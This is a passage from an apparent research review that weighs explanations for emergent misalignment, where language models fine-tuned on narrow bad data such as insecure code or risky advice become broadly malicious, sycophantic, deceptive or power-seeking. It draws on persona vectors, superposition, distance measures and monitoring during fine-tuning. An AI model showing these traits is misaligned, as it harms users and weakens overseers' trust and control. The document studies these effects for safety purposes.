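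The model that recovered through health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that recovered through secure code. An upstream feature would explain this if the first round of training had both strengthened a persona and taught a specific coding habit. Training on good health advice could then weaken the persona without changing the habit.

### Persona vectors

A sparse autoencoder finds features first and leaves researchers to work out what they mean. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a method that starts from a trait instead, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes. Given a trait such as "evil" and a short description of it, an automated pipeline writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

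*v* = mean(*h* when the model shows the trait) − mean(*h* when it does not)

The researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding a vector to a model's activations made the model show that trait. They then fine-tuned models on datasets that changed several traits together. One dataset contained only wrong answers to maths problems, yet the model trained on it scored higher on all three traits.

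Researchers can also use the vectors to predict such changes before training. Chen's team measured how strongly training examples activate each vector, and Anthropic reports that this measure predicted well which datasets would bring out which traits. The team also tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Training on examples that strongly activated the sycophancy vector made a model more sycophantic than training on random ones did, and the examples with the lowest activation usually had the opposite effect. This held even after another language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Requests for romantic role-play were among the less obvious examples that activated the sycophancy vector.

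These results connect an internal direction to a trait that a reader would miss in the data. They are weaker evidence on whether traits share a direction, because the sycophancy vector was used to predict sycophancy and the evil vector to predict evil. A stronger test would use one vector to predict behaviour in general.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned four open models with seven to nine billion parameters and tracked how far the activations moved along an evil vector of Chen's type. They used this movement to predict whether more than 6% of the model's answers to Betley's questions would be misaligned. On datasets not used to set up the predictor, it missed only 8 of 217 misaligned checkpoints (saved stages of training), but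 it raised false alarms on 64 of 251 safe ones. Broad misalignment was therefore nearly always accompanied by a shift along the evil vector, though the shift quite often occurred without broad misalignment.

A trait's vector depends heavily on how researchers extract it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares vectors extracted from descriptions of a character, from dialogue and from narration. In two families of open models, vectors for the same trait from different methods had cosine similarities below 0.5. In one of them, Apertus-8B, the dialogue vectors had an average steering effect of 18.6 on dialogue prompts and 5.3 on narration prompts, with wide variation between prompts. If two vectors for the same trait can differ this much, a similarity of 0.4 between vectors for two different traits is hard to interpret.

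*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found a similar gap between methods. It uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from the original and fine-tuned models together. In a Qwen model that had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice, it identified one main feature, which could steer several kinds of misbehaviour. Of all the features it found, this one was the most similar to the evil persona vector, but the cosine similarity was only 0.171, which is about ten times what chance would give but still low. The feature was just as similar, at 0.175, to a vector for refusing requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) also suggests that persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal. A vector labelled "evil" may therefore represent a good deal besides evil, and this may explain some of its power to predict other traits.

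### Spillover between neighbouring features

Minegishi and colleagues offer the clearest version of the overlap mechanism. Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code moves the activations a distance α along the direction for insecure code:

Δ*h* ≈ α *d*_insecure

To read off how much another feature *j* has changed, project this movement onto its direction:

Δ*f*ⱼ ≈ *d*ⱼ · Δ*h* ≈ α (*d*ⱼ · *d*_insecure)

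If all directions have length 1, the inner product in brackets is the cosine similarity between the two directions. Feature *j* therefore changes in proportion to its similarity to the feature that training targets.

For example, let the targeted feature be *d*₁ = (1, 0) and its neighbour *d*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose training moves the activations by 2 along *d*₁, a change of (2, 0). The targeted feature rises by 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2, and the neighbour rises by 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2. The neighbour therefore gains 60% as much as the target, although no training example targeted it. The neighbour would not have changed if *d*₂ were (0, 1), and it would have fallen by 1.2 if *d*₂ were (−0.6, 0.8).

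The derivation assumes that strengthening insecure-code features during training also strengthens them on unrelated questions. But a model could learn to activate these features only when someone asks for code. Minegishi and colleagues checked this in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. On general questions such as "What is your wish?", the model's activations quickly became more similar to the insecure-code features during training, and the number of misaligned answers grew as they did. The activations' similarity to secure-code features stayed flat or fell.

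A harder problem is that the overlap exists before fine-tuning. By the same formula, a model should become more hostile just from reading insecure code, because the active insecure-code feature also partly activates its neighbours. Ordinary models don't start abusing users when they review insecure code. They must have some way of suppressing interference, perhaps a threshold like the one in a sparse autoencoder, which sets weak signals to zero. For spillover to matter, fine-tuning has to push the neighbour above the level the model normally suppresses, and the formula doesn't give that level.

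### Does similarity follow misalignment?

Minegishi and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning five open models on secure and insecure code. They used existing sparse autoencoders to pick the 100 features most closely associated with each of three categories: insecure code, secure code, and toxic text. For each code feature, they took the highest similarity to any toxic feature, then averaged these values. They also counted misaligned answers to eight of Betley's questions.

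| Model | Secure–toxic similarity | Insecure–toxic similarity | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, insecure code is closer than secure code to toxic text and produces more misalignment. By the formula, a step of 2 along a typical insecure-code feature in Gemma-2 2B would raise the nearest toxic feature by about 0.42, compared with 0.09 for a secure-code feature. Wrong advice on health, careers and law was also closer to toxic text than correct advice was. Within the Gemma family, similarity and misalignment both decrease as the models get larger.

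The pattern does not hold across model families. Llama-3.1 8B has by far the highest similarity but gave only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss 20B has a little over half that similarity and gave 81. The correlation over all five models is 0.03. The low correlation may be partly a measurement problem, because each family has its own sparse autoencoder and the similarities may not be on a common scale. Five models are also too few to establish a correlation or rule one out.

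The Gemma trend is also uncertain, because it rests on three models that differ in size. Anything that makes larger models more resistant would produce the same ordering. The secure-code results for these models don't fit the trend, since their similarities are nearly identical but one model gave 56 misaligned answers and another gave none. When the models were fine-tuned on wrong advice instead of insecure code, Gemma-2 9B became more misaligned than the 2B model on all three subjects. After bad health advice, for instance, the 9B model gave 546 misaligned answers and the 2B model gave 297.

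It is also unclear how well the toxic features represent malice. The researchers chose them using texts that score high on toxicity, and the features mostly promote swear words and insults. A model that politely recommends robbing a bank shows a different trait. The averages also don't show whether the link comes from superposition or from features that belong to both categories. Even without superposition, the average would be 0.209 if 17 of the 100 insecure-code features were on the toxic list and the rest were no closer to toxic text than secure-code features are.

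The filtering experiment is more persuasive. Minegishi and colleagues took a mixture of secure and insecure code, removed the half whose features were closest to the toxic ones, and trained Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, or by 34.5%. Removing a random half left 84. Removing the examples that a language model picked out as harmful left 59, so filtering by features reduced misaligned answers only slightly more. But the model trained on the feature-filtered data predicted insecure code better than the one trained on the data filtered by the language model, and about as well as the one trained on the random half. Compared with random removal, filtering by features apparently made the model less misaligned with little effect on how well it learned the coding flaw.

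That result is consistent with overlap, but also with an upstream feature or an inference about the author, since the examples closest to toxic text may be the ones that most suggest bad intent. Minegishi and colleagues call their analysis mainly correlational. A direct test of overlap would require changing the angle between two features and checking whether the misalignment changes with it.

Betley's educational control is also hard to explain this way. Training on the same code should strengthen the same features and spill over into the same neighbours, whatever the user's reason for asking. Supporters of overlap could say that the relevant feature represents harm to an unsuspecting user, and that a teacher's request keeps it inactive. But such a feature describes the intention behind the code, which brings the account close to one based on an upstream persona. However, Nadaf found that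 the educational request changed only a small part of the first update in a Qwen model, which is roughly what spillover from the code itself would predict.

### Seven trait directions

Similarities between whole traits matter more for most questions about entanglement than those between code and swearing. Nghiem and colleagues measured the similarities among seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions, scaled to length 1.

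The directions for the first four traits form one group, and those for the last three form another. The table gives the average cosine similarity for pairs of directions within each group and across the two groups.

| Model | Honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility | Sycophancy, power-seeking, confidence | Across the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.371 | 0.294 | −0.381 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.384 | 0.207 | −0.336 |
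| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.244 | 0.007 | −0.202 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.381 | 0.367 | −0.454 |

If these numbers determined the effects of fine-tuning, training a model to be less honest should make it less helpful, less harmless and more power-seeking. Training Qwen to be sycophantic should, on average, have little effect on its confidence or power-seeking. However, part of the pattern comes from the instructions. One instruction against power-seeking tells the model that it is fully corrigible, so power-seeking and corrigibility would appear opposed whatever the model had learned in pretraining.

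The internal changes during fine-tuning follow the pattern. Nghiem and colleagues measured how far each model's average activations moved along the seven directions after training on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a set that included compliance with harmful requests, and ordinary maths. A single combination of the seven directions accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs. Movement along this combination lowers harmlessness and helpfulness most, lowers honesty and corrigibility less, and raises power-seeking and confidence. In later tests, a predictor that used only the honesty direction missed 2.8% of the misaligned checkpoints, while one that used all seven missed 1.8%.

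Overlap between the trait directions could have produced this result by itself, because movement along one direction also counts as movement along similar directions. The researchers therefore corrected for the similarities. A single combination of traits still accounted for between 67% and 98% of the variation within each model, although the figure for all four models together dropped to 57%. The traits still moved together after the correction, so overlap can't be the only cause, and an upstream feature would be a more natural explanation.

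But this common movement is not misalignment itself. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless maths moved the activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The distance moved doesn't determine how often a model gives misaligned answers either. Two Llama models, one trained on insecure code and the other on subtle misinformation, had moved almost equally far along the common direction, but the first gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the second 29.2%. Their movements along the individual traits differed, which is why the predictor that used all seven directions did better than one that used only the common direction.

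None of this shows that similar directions predict which behaviours change together. Nghiem and colleagues tested behaviour on all seven traits, with 20 prompts for each, but combined the results into one safety score. They advise treating the seven directions as a joint system of coordinates rather than as separate measures of behaviour.

Similarities from different studies are also hard to combine. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports average similarities between trait directions of 0.215 and 0.146 in two Qwen3.5 models, and of 0.090 and 0.078 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and concludes that traits are more entangled in the Qwen models' representations. Among the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, however, an earlier Qwen model had the weakest similarities. The studies used different traits and model versions, so both results may be right, but they don't yet show which models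 generally entangle traits most.

Steering gives some evidence that the angles matter for behaviour. According to *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for different personality traits are not at right angles, and steering one trait has predictable side effects on others. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) tried to remove such side effects by forcing the directions for five broad personality traits to be at right angles. The similarities shrank, but steering became much weaker, so the researchers settled for separating only pairs with a similarity above 0.5. They believe that some traits rely on common structure that the model needs. Whether or not they are right, geometry accounts for part of the weakening. In the two-dimensional example, removing the overlap with *d*₁ from *d*₂ leaves (0, 0.8), and steering with that vector raises the second feature by only 64% as much as before.

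*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned three models on one trait at a time and measured how the other traits changed, which is the closest thing to a behavioural version of the seven-trait matrix. The three models' spillover patterns had an average rank correlation of 0.69. There would be little reason to expect this much agreement if spillover came only from accidents in how each model packs its features. However, two of the three are versions of the same Qwen model, which probably raises the figure. The correlations between traits in human personality research predicted the spillover less well, at 0.32.

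Some of the spillover was also stronger in one direction than the other. In people, spitefulness goes together with "dark" traits such as psychopathy, but in the models it behaved more like a consequence of those traits. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so by the spillover formula an equal step along either trait should have an equal effect on the other. Unequal steps could explain some of the asymmetry. An upstream feature could explain more, because training on one trait may greatly strengthen the feature while training on another mostly changes that trait alone.

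## Accounts that need neither explanation

Training any network on some inputs changes how it responds to similar ones. Broad misalignment could be an ordinary case of this generalisation, requiring neither an inferred character nor a special feature for malice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues for this view. Its main evidence is that the model's activations before fine-tuning predict which prompts it will answer badly afterwards.

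### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues ran each original model on its future training prompts and recorded the activations at a middle layer at the end of each prompt. They averaged these into a single point, *μ*. The distance of a new prompt *x*, with activations *h*(*x*), is then

*d*(*x*) = 1 − cos(*h*(*x*), *μ*)

The distance is 0 if the prompt's activations point the same way as the average, and 1 if they are at right angles to it.

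The team fine-tuned six open models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They tested the models on 822 real chatbot prompts, keeping only those that a small model answered harmfully when told to be evil. Another language model scored how evil each answer was from 0 to 100. The team sorted the prompts by distance, put them into bins of up to 20, and averaged the scores in each bin.

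In all 12 settings, the closer bins got more evil answers. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals −1 when one exactly reverses the other, averaged −0.73. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the closer prompts do not simply draw worse answers from any model.

The correlation of −0.73 is across bins of prompts, and single prompts may be much less predictable. If distance explained only 5% of the variance in evilness between single prompts (a correlation of −0.22), averaging 20 prompts at a similar distance would cut the unexplained variance to a twentieth. Distance would then explain 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95/20), or 51%, of the variance between bins, a correlation of −0.72. Li and colleagues also report the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, though the pattern held across many layers.

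Open-endedness is another possible confounder. For the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, and a request for advice leaves more room for an evil answer than a request for a translation does. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no strong link between it and closeness to the training data.

Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. When the researchers added random tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of Betley's eight questions, the evilness scores for a question spread over 51 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. The correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07 for these changes and for paraphrases. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But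 fitting it requires a model that is already misaligned, so researchers can't use it to predict misalignment before training.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that in two Qwen models, a single prompt's activations before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variance in its score afterwards. As a plausible mechanism, the paper reports that test prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts tended to move in a similar way during fine-tuning. At a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how similarly they moved, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%.

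### The same content in another format

If generalisation depends on similarity to the training prompts, the format of those prompts should matter. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art as code, and insecure code as advice. In the code version of the taste data, for example, the user requests a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns out-of-tune recorder solos as the answer. Data in the advice format, which is closer to the test questions, caused significantly more misalignment than data in the code format. Switching from advice to code reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

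This is a large effect for something that most accounts of personas don't mention. However, the two versions give slightly different evidence about a character. In one insecure-code example, the original answer contains a flawed filter for web addresses, while the advice version contains the same filter and adds that tightening it would be unnecessarily fussy. A programmer who defends a flaw looks worse than one who overlooks it, so a persona account also predicts more misalignment from the advice version. Similarly, a taste that someone states in conversation may reveal more about them than a string returned by a function they were asked to write. A cleaner experiment would change the format and check, perhaps using a base model, that the new version suggests the same kind of author.

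### A model told to be evil

Li and colleagues also tested the persona explanation directly by comparing fine-tuned models with original models playing an evil character. They told one set of the original models to be evil and showed another set eight examples of evil answers. This time they used 2,000 chatbot prompts without filtering. The table gives the correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure-code data.

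| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | 0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Average correlation | −0.745 | −0.082 | 0.429 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. The averages support a difference, but telling Olmo to be evil produced as strong a correlation as fine-tuning it did. The average correlation for models told to be evil, −0.082, is close to zero partly because the correlations for Olmo and Gemma cancel out.

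A bigger problem is that distance was measured from the insecure code. The prompted models had never seen that code, so there was no reason for their behaviour to depend on how close a question was to it. For the models that saw eight evil answers, distance from the eight questions paired with those answers would be a fairer measure. Also, an instruction to be evil is present in every conversation, whereas fine-tuning does not specify when the new behaviour should apply.

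The results therefore count against a persona that fine-tuning switches on equally in all contexts, but not against one that appears mainly in contexts like the training data, which Marks and colleagues allow for. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Betley and others that produced such a persona. They trained a model on a mix of 97% ordinary data and 3% harmless facts about Hitler in a special format. The model was broadly misaligned only when a prompt asked for that format.

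Saxena showed that the ordinary data isn't necessary. He fine-tuned three open models only on harmful medical answers, and each request asked for a reply between a start tag and an end tag. On Betley's eight questions, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers were misaligned when the question included that instruction, and at most 1.0% when it didn't. In another version, the training requests told the model to begin its reply with "it looks like a duck", and 17.5% of answers were misaligned at test time. Changing the phrase to "it quacks like a duck" raised this to 23.8%. The separation was weaker for financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned even without the cue.

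Distance from the training prompts could also explain Saxena's results, because a question that ends with the training instruction is probably closer to those prompts. Misalignment would appear in the same places whether a persona or plain generalisation fades with distance, so this kind of evidence can't distinguish between the two.

The distance account differs more from the other two explanations on which behavior appears. Distance may predict that a fine-tuned model will answer a question about boredom badly, but not why the answer is malicious rather than just careless or full of code. For training on security holes to lead to poisoned muffins, the model must in some way treat the two as the same kind of thing, and the text-correlation and shared-feature explanations both try to account for how. Similarly, distance might predict which questions get an outdated answer from the model that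 learned archaic bird names, but not why it answers with the number 38. Li and colleagues have a good account of how far misalignment spreads, but one of the other explanations is still needed to show why a second trait is involved at all.

### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Training data often fits both a narrow rule and a broad one. Thousands of bad medical answers, for example, fit a rule to give bad advice only about medicine and a rule to give it about everything. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, ask why models tend to learn the broad rule.

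They first established that a model can learn the narrow one if training includes a penalty based on *KL divergence*. This measures how far one set of probabilities, *Q*, departs from another, *P*:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*))

The sum runs over the possible outputs *y*, and the result is 0 only when the two sets are identical. Suppose the original model gives good advice on some question with probability 0.99 and bad advice with probability 0.01. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.98 and 0.02, the divergence is about 0.003 with natural logarithms. If it changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.31. Training then minimises

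total loss = loss on the narrow data + λ × KL divergence

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. On questions outside the narrow task, such a penalty makes it expensive for the model to depart from its old behaviour, while it remains free to learn the bad medical advice.

The narrow solution exists, so a lack of capacity can't explain why ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it. Soligo and colleagues found a linear direction for each solution and compared the two in three ways.

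One account is that a general solution reaches a lower loss than a narrow one. The loss measures how improbable the training answers are under the model, so a word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to it and one with probability 0.6 adds 0.51. Gradient descent reduces the loss and does not otherwise favor either solution. If the general solution fits the data better, or fits it equally well with a smaller change to the model, ordinary training will tend to find it.

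The general solution also keeps more of its performance on the training task than the narrow one does when researchers perturb what the model has learned. Training is noisy because each update uses only a few examples, so a solution that small disturbances would spoil is harder to reach and to keep.

Finally, the general direction has a larger effect on the model's predictions for pretraining text. Fine-tuning can change behaviour a lot by using a direction the model already relies on, whereas it would have to build up a direction the model hardly uses.

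A direction for general misalignment is presumably useful for predicting pretraining text because the text contains many people and characters who behave badly across many situations. People who are harmful only when the subject is medicine are much rarer, so a model gains little by representing them. If that is right, the broad solution is easier to learn partly because of which traits go together in pretraining text. The differences in loss and robustness may have the same origin, since pretraining provides far more opportunity to refine the general direction. The ease-of-learning account also still assumes a shared direction, and seems to explain only why training uses it when a narrower one is available.

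Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules, hoping that some run would learn the advice equally well but behave better elsewhere. They found no meaningful case. They tested only one model and one dataset, but the result is consistent with the claim that ordinary training rarely finds the narrow solution.

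Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. These accounts may therefore make the result "expected", as Li and colleagues put it, only in hindsight. Critics make the same objection to the persona selection model, but it applies at least as much to ordinary generalisation.

### Forgetting the safety training

Fine-tuning could also make a model misbehave by weakening the effects of its earlier safety training, so that behaviors from before that training return. Unlike general damage, this could leave the model fluent and capable.

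If forgetting were the main cause, a misaligned model should resemble its base model question by question. On 320 questions designed to draw out harmful answers, Zhang and colleagues found that the two models' scores correlated only weakly, at 0.30 on average, or about 9% of the variance. The models' average scores usually differed as well.

They also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people wrote on a question-and-answer site. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, which forgetting could explain. The most downvoted answers to the same questions caused more, so the content of the answers matters too. Betley's secure-code control is also hard to explain by forgetting, because it involved a similar amount of fine-tuning but caused no misalignment.

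### Forecasting how far a trait will spread

A developer who can predict how much a trait will spread may not need to know why it spreads. Mukherjee and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between a trait's converted rates on two subjects, and tested whether it could predict the behaviour of a new model. They fitted the line on four of their five models and used it to predict the fifth model's rate on an untrained subject from its rate on the trained one.

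The forecasts had a median *R*² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always giving the average. Some of the unsafe-advice forecasts fit poorly. When models trained on extreme sports were tested on medical questions, the slope relating the decline in their medical answers to the decline in their sports advice was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B but between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. A line fitted to those four would overestimate how much OLMo's medical answers worsen.

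Standard ways of restraining training made little difference to the slope of the line. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slope for unsafe advice varied by at most 0.13 when the researchers penalised large parameters or trained only a small set of added ones. Such methods reduce the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trait. This fits the ease-of-learning account, because a general restraint does not distinguish the questions where the model should show the trait from those where it should not, whereas a KL penalty on other questions discourages the model from changing its answers to them.

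Steering the model by adding an unsafe direction to its activations had the strongest effect at middle layers, though the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Fine-tuning, by contrast, spread the trait further when it changed earlier layers. A simple shared-feature account does not easily explain why the layers where steering most readily brings out unsafe behaviour differ from those where training spreads it furthest.

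The forecasts also cover only one trait at a time, so a developer can't use them to predict whether training on unsafe advice will make a model more deceptive. And someone has to fit a separate line for each new pair of subjects, using models that already show the trait.

### Answer length and the eight questions

Some of what these accounts try to explain may come from accidental properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and repeatedly switched between training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers and on the safe ones. Risky answers made the model misaligned, as expected. Training on about 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse this, and the model stayed aligned even when the team resumed training on risky answers.

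The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the fast and lasting recovery largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. The long answers may have taught the model a separate style that came with safe behaviour, and the short risky answers may have done little to change that style, but the experiment doesn't test this.

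The misalignment remained after the correction, so answer length doesn't explain it away. But the finding weakens arguments based on how quickly misalignment can be reversed. GPT-4o's recovery after 120 examples of secure code counts against a literal Bayesian account only if it was fast because of what those examples contained. Rao and colleagues used a different model and different data, so they haven't shown that length affected GPT-4o's recovery, but anyone using that recovery as evidence should check whether it did.

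Their own measurements use Betley's eight questions, with 50 answers to each. Collecting more answers per question reduces the random error in each question's result, but not the uncertainty about whether these questions are typical. Suppose a model's rate of misaligned answers varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With eight questions, the average has a standard error of about 20/√8, or about 7 points, however many answers they collect. With 200 questions, it is 1.4 points.

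Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in their search for a narrow solution. They looked for the largest harmlessness gap between two runs where the more harmless run also had the lower training loss, since a large gap might reveal a better solution. The largest gap was 18.8 points out of 100 on 24 everyday questions. It shrank to 4.1 on 200 questions of the same kind, and no longer suggested a better solution.

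A small set of questions can still measure the overall size of the change reasonably well. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with about 3,200 test items, leaving out items on the training subject. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the rate on Betley's eight questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average change in the eight behaviours.

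It was much less informative about which behaviours had changed, leaving 40.5% of the variation in the models' profiles unexplained. Domingues and colleagues divide each change by the most that the behaviour could still have worsened, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. In 68% of the pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.2. These large differences were most often in deception. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, yet their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. An experimenter who relied on those questions would have concluded that training on insecure code had not changed any other behaviour in these models.

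## Whether text correlations create the shared features

If pretraining builds the shared features out of correlations in text, the two main explanations describe different stages of one process. Marks and colleagues hold this view. They argue that fine-tuning changes the Assistant through representations of characters that the model formed in pretraining, and they cite the toxic persona feature as evidence. But a feature can respond to text about bad characters even if correlations between traits in that text didn't create it, so the claim that they did needs separate evidence.

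### Three ways the explanations could fit together

Text correlations could affect fine-tuning entirely through shared features. Some traits often appear together in characters in the pretraining text, so the model learns a feature shared by those traits. Fine-tuning on one trait strengthens this feature, which changes the other traits. If the whole effect passes through the feature, blocking it should stop the other traits from changing, even though the pretraining text is the same.

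Alternatively, the model might group traits in ways the text doesn't. Superposition could put two traits' directions close together because the model has more features than dimensions, or one internal computation could happen to serve two unrelated traits. In either case, nobody could predict from the corpus alone which traits fine-tuning would link.

Correlations in text could also make traits move together through many separate associations. For example, a model might learn that people who plant security holes tend to lie and that they tend to make threats, without having a feature for that type of person. Blocking a single direction would then remove little of the effect. It is hard to rule this out using persona vectors. Marks and colleagues note that the "evil" vector breaks down into smaller features, such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Because a persona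 vector is the difference between two averages, it would be a single direction whether the model had one feature for evil or many that were often active together.

If researchers fine-tune a model on trait A and then measure trait B, the predicted change in B depends on how the two traits are related in the pretraining text and within the model.

| | A and B share a feature or have overlapping directions | A and B have neither |
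|---|---|---|
| **The same characters often have both** | Both explanations: B changes | Text correlations: B changes. Shared features: B stays the same |
| **They go together no more than chance** | Text correlations: B stays the same. Shared features: B changes | Both explanations: B stays the same |

Only pairs of traits in the top-right and bottom-left cells can distinguish the two explanations. Malice and planting security holes probably belong in the top left, so repeating Betley's experiment, however carefully, can't show which explanation is right. If text correlations fully account for the shared features, few pairs would fall in the top-right or bottom-left cells, because the model would link the same traits that the text links. Looking for the right pair then wouldn't help much, and researchers would have to change the text or the model instead.

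### Candidates for the mixed cells

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a possible top-right case. It covers five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, tool use, persistence, deference and how it judges risk. The steering directions are nearly at right angles (the highest cosine similarity is 0.086), yet steering for one trait also changed behaviour associated with the others. The paper concludes that the traits share an axis in behaviour but no single direction in the activations.

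Right angles between the trait directions would favour separate associations if autonomous, persistent and undeferential characters go together in text, which is plausible. However, directions at right angles in one layer can still contribute to the same feature in a later one. If the later feature depends on the direction (0.71, 0.71), one unit of steering along either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises it by 0.71. So although a small angle between two directions is evidence that they overlap, a right angle is not good evidence that the traits share nothing inside the model.

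Intuition is also a poor guide to which row a pair belongs in. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a correlation of 0.601. The text may well link these traits, since personality research generally finds that people who score high on neuroticism score somewhat lower on conscientiousness. But someone who expects nervous people to be careful would put the pair in the bottom left. Agreeableness and openness, whose directions overlap in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, are a better candidate for the bottom left, since psychologists treat them as separate dimensions of personality. Even so, writers may tend to make pleasant characters open-minded, so someone would have to count how often the two traits appear together in the text.

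The columns are hard to measure too. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the directions for the same two attributes can be nearly at right angles in one layer and strongly opposed in another. The examples used to find the directions can also create an overlap. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, with messy results, probably because some examples written to show one also showed the other. Such an overlap comes from the researchers' examples, so it is little evidence about pretraining.

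### Co-occurrence and geometry

If text correlations create the shared features, pretraining must turn co-occurrence into shared or overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied this step in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and are trained to reconstruct it. Some of their data had sets of features that were always active together, and other data had sets whose features were never active together.

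With two pairs of co-occurring features and two dimensions, training put the members of each pair at right angles. Overlap does harm when both features are active, so it does the most harm between features that usually appear together. With three pairs in two dimensions, there was no room for this, and the members of each pair ended up side by side. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

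If space is tighter still, two co-occurring features *a* and *b* can merge. The network keeps only their sum, (*a* + *b*)/√2, and discards the difference, (*a* − *b*)/√2. An input with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 is stored as 0.71, and the best linear reconstruction is *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5, the same as for an input with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. This is the most complete form of a shared feature, and training that acted on it could not change one trait without the other. In the experiment with three pairs, every pair merged when features were active in roughly 25% to 50% of inputs, and none merged when they were active in less than about 5%. Malice is presumably rare enough to fall in the second range, so the toy model gives little reason to expect it to merge with another trait.

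These results support the causal chain less than people sometimes assume. Minegishi and colleagues cite them as evidence that features which occur together cluster together, but the features clustered only when their directions could not all be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues also trained a larger network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten co-occurring features. Within each set, the directions were nearly at right angles. Each set filled all ten dimensions, so the overlap had to be between features from different sets, which did not occur together in the data. If language models worked like this, superposition would tend to link traits that do not occur together in the text.

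Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a different pattern with real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, leaving out function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained a small network to compress these records and rebuild them. For word *i*, with direction *w*ᵢ and presence *f*ᵢ, the network's output is

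*f̂*ᵢ = ReLU(|*w*ᵢ|² *f*ᵢ + Σ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ)

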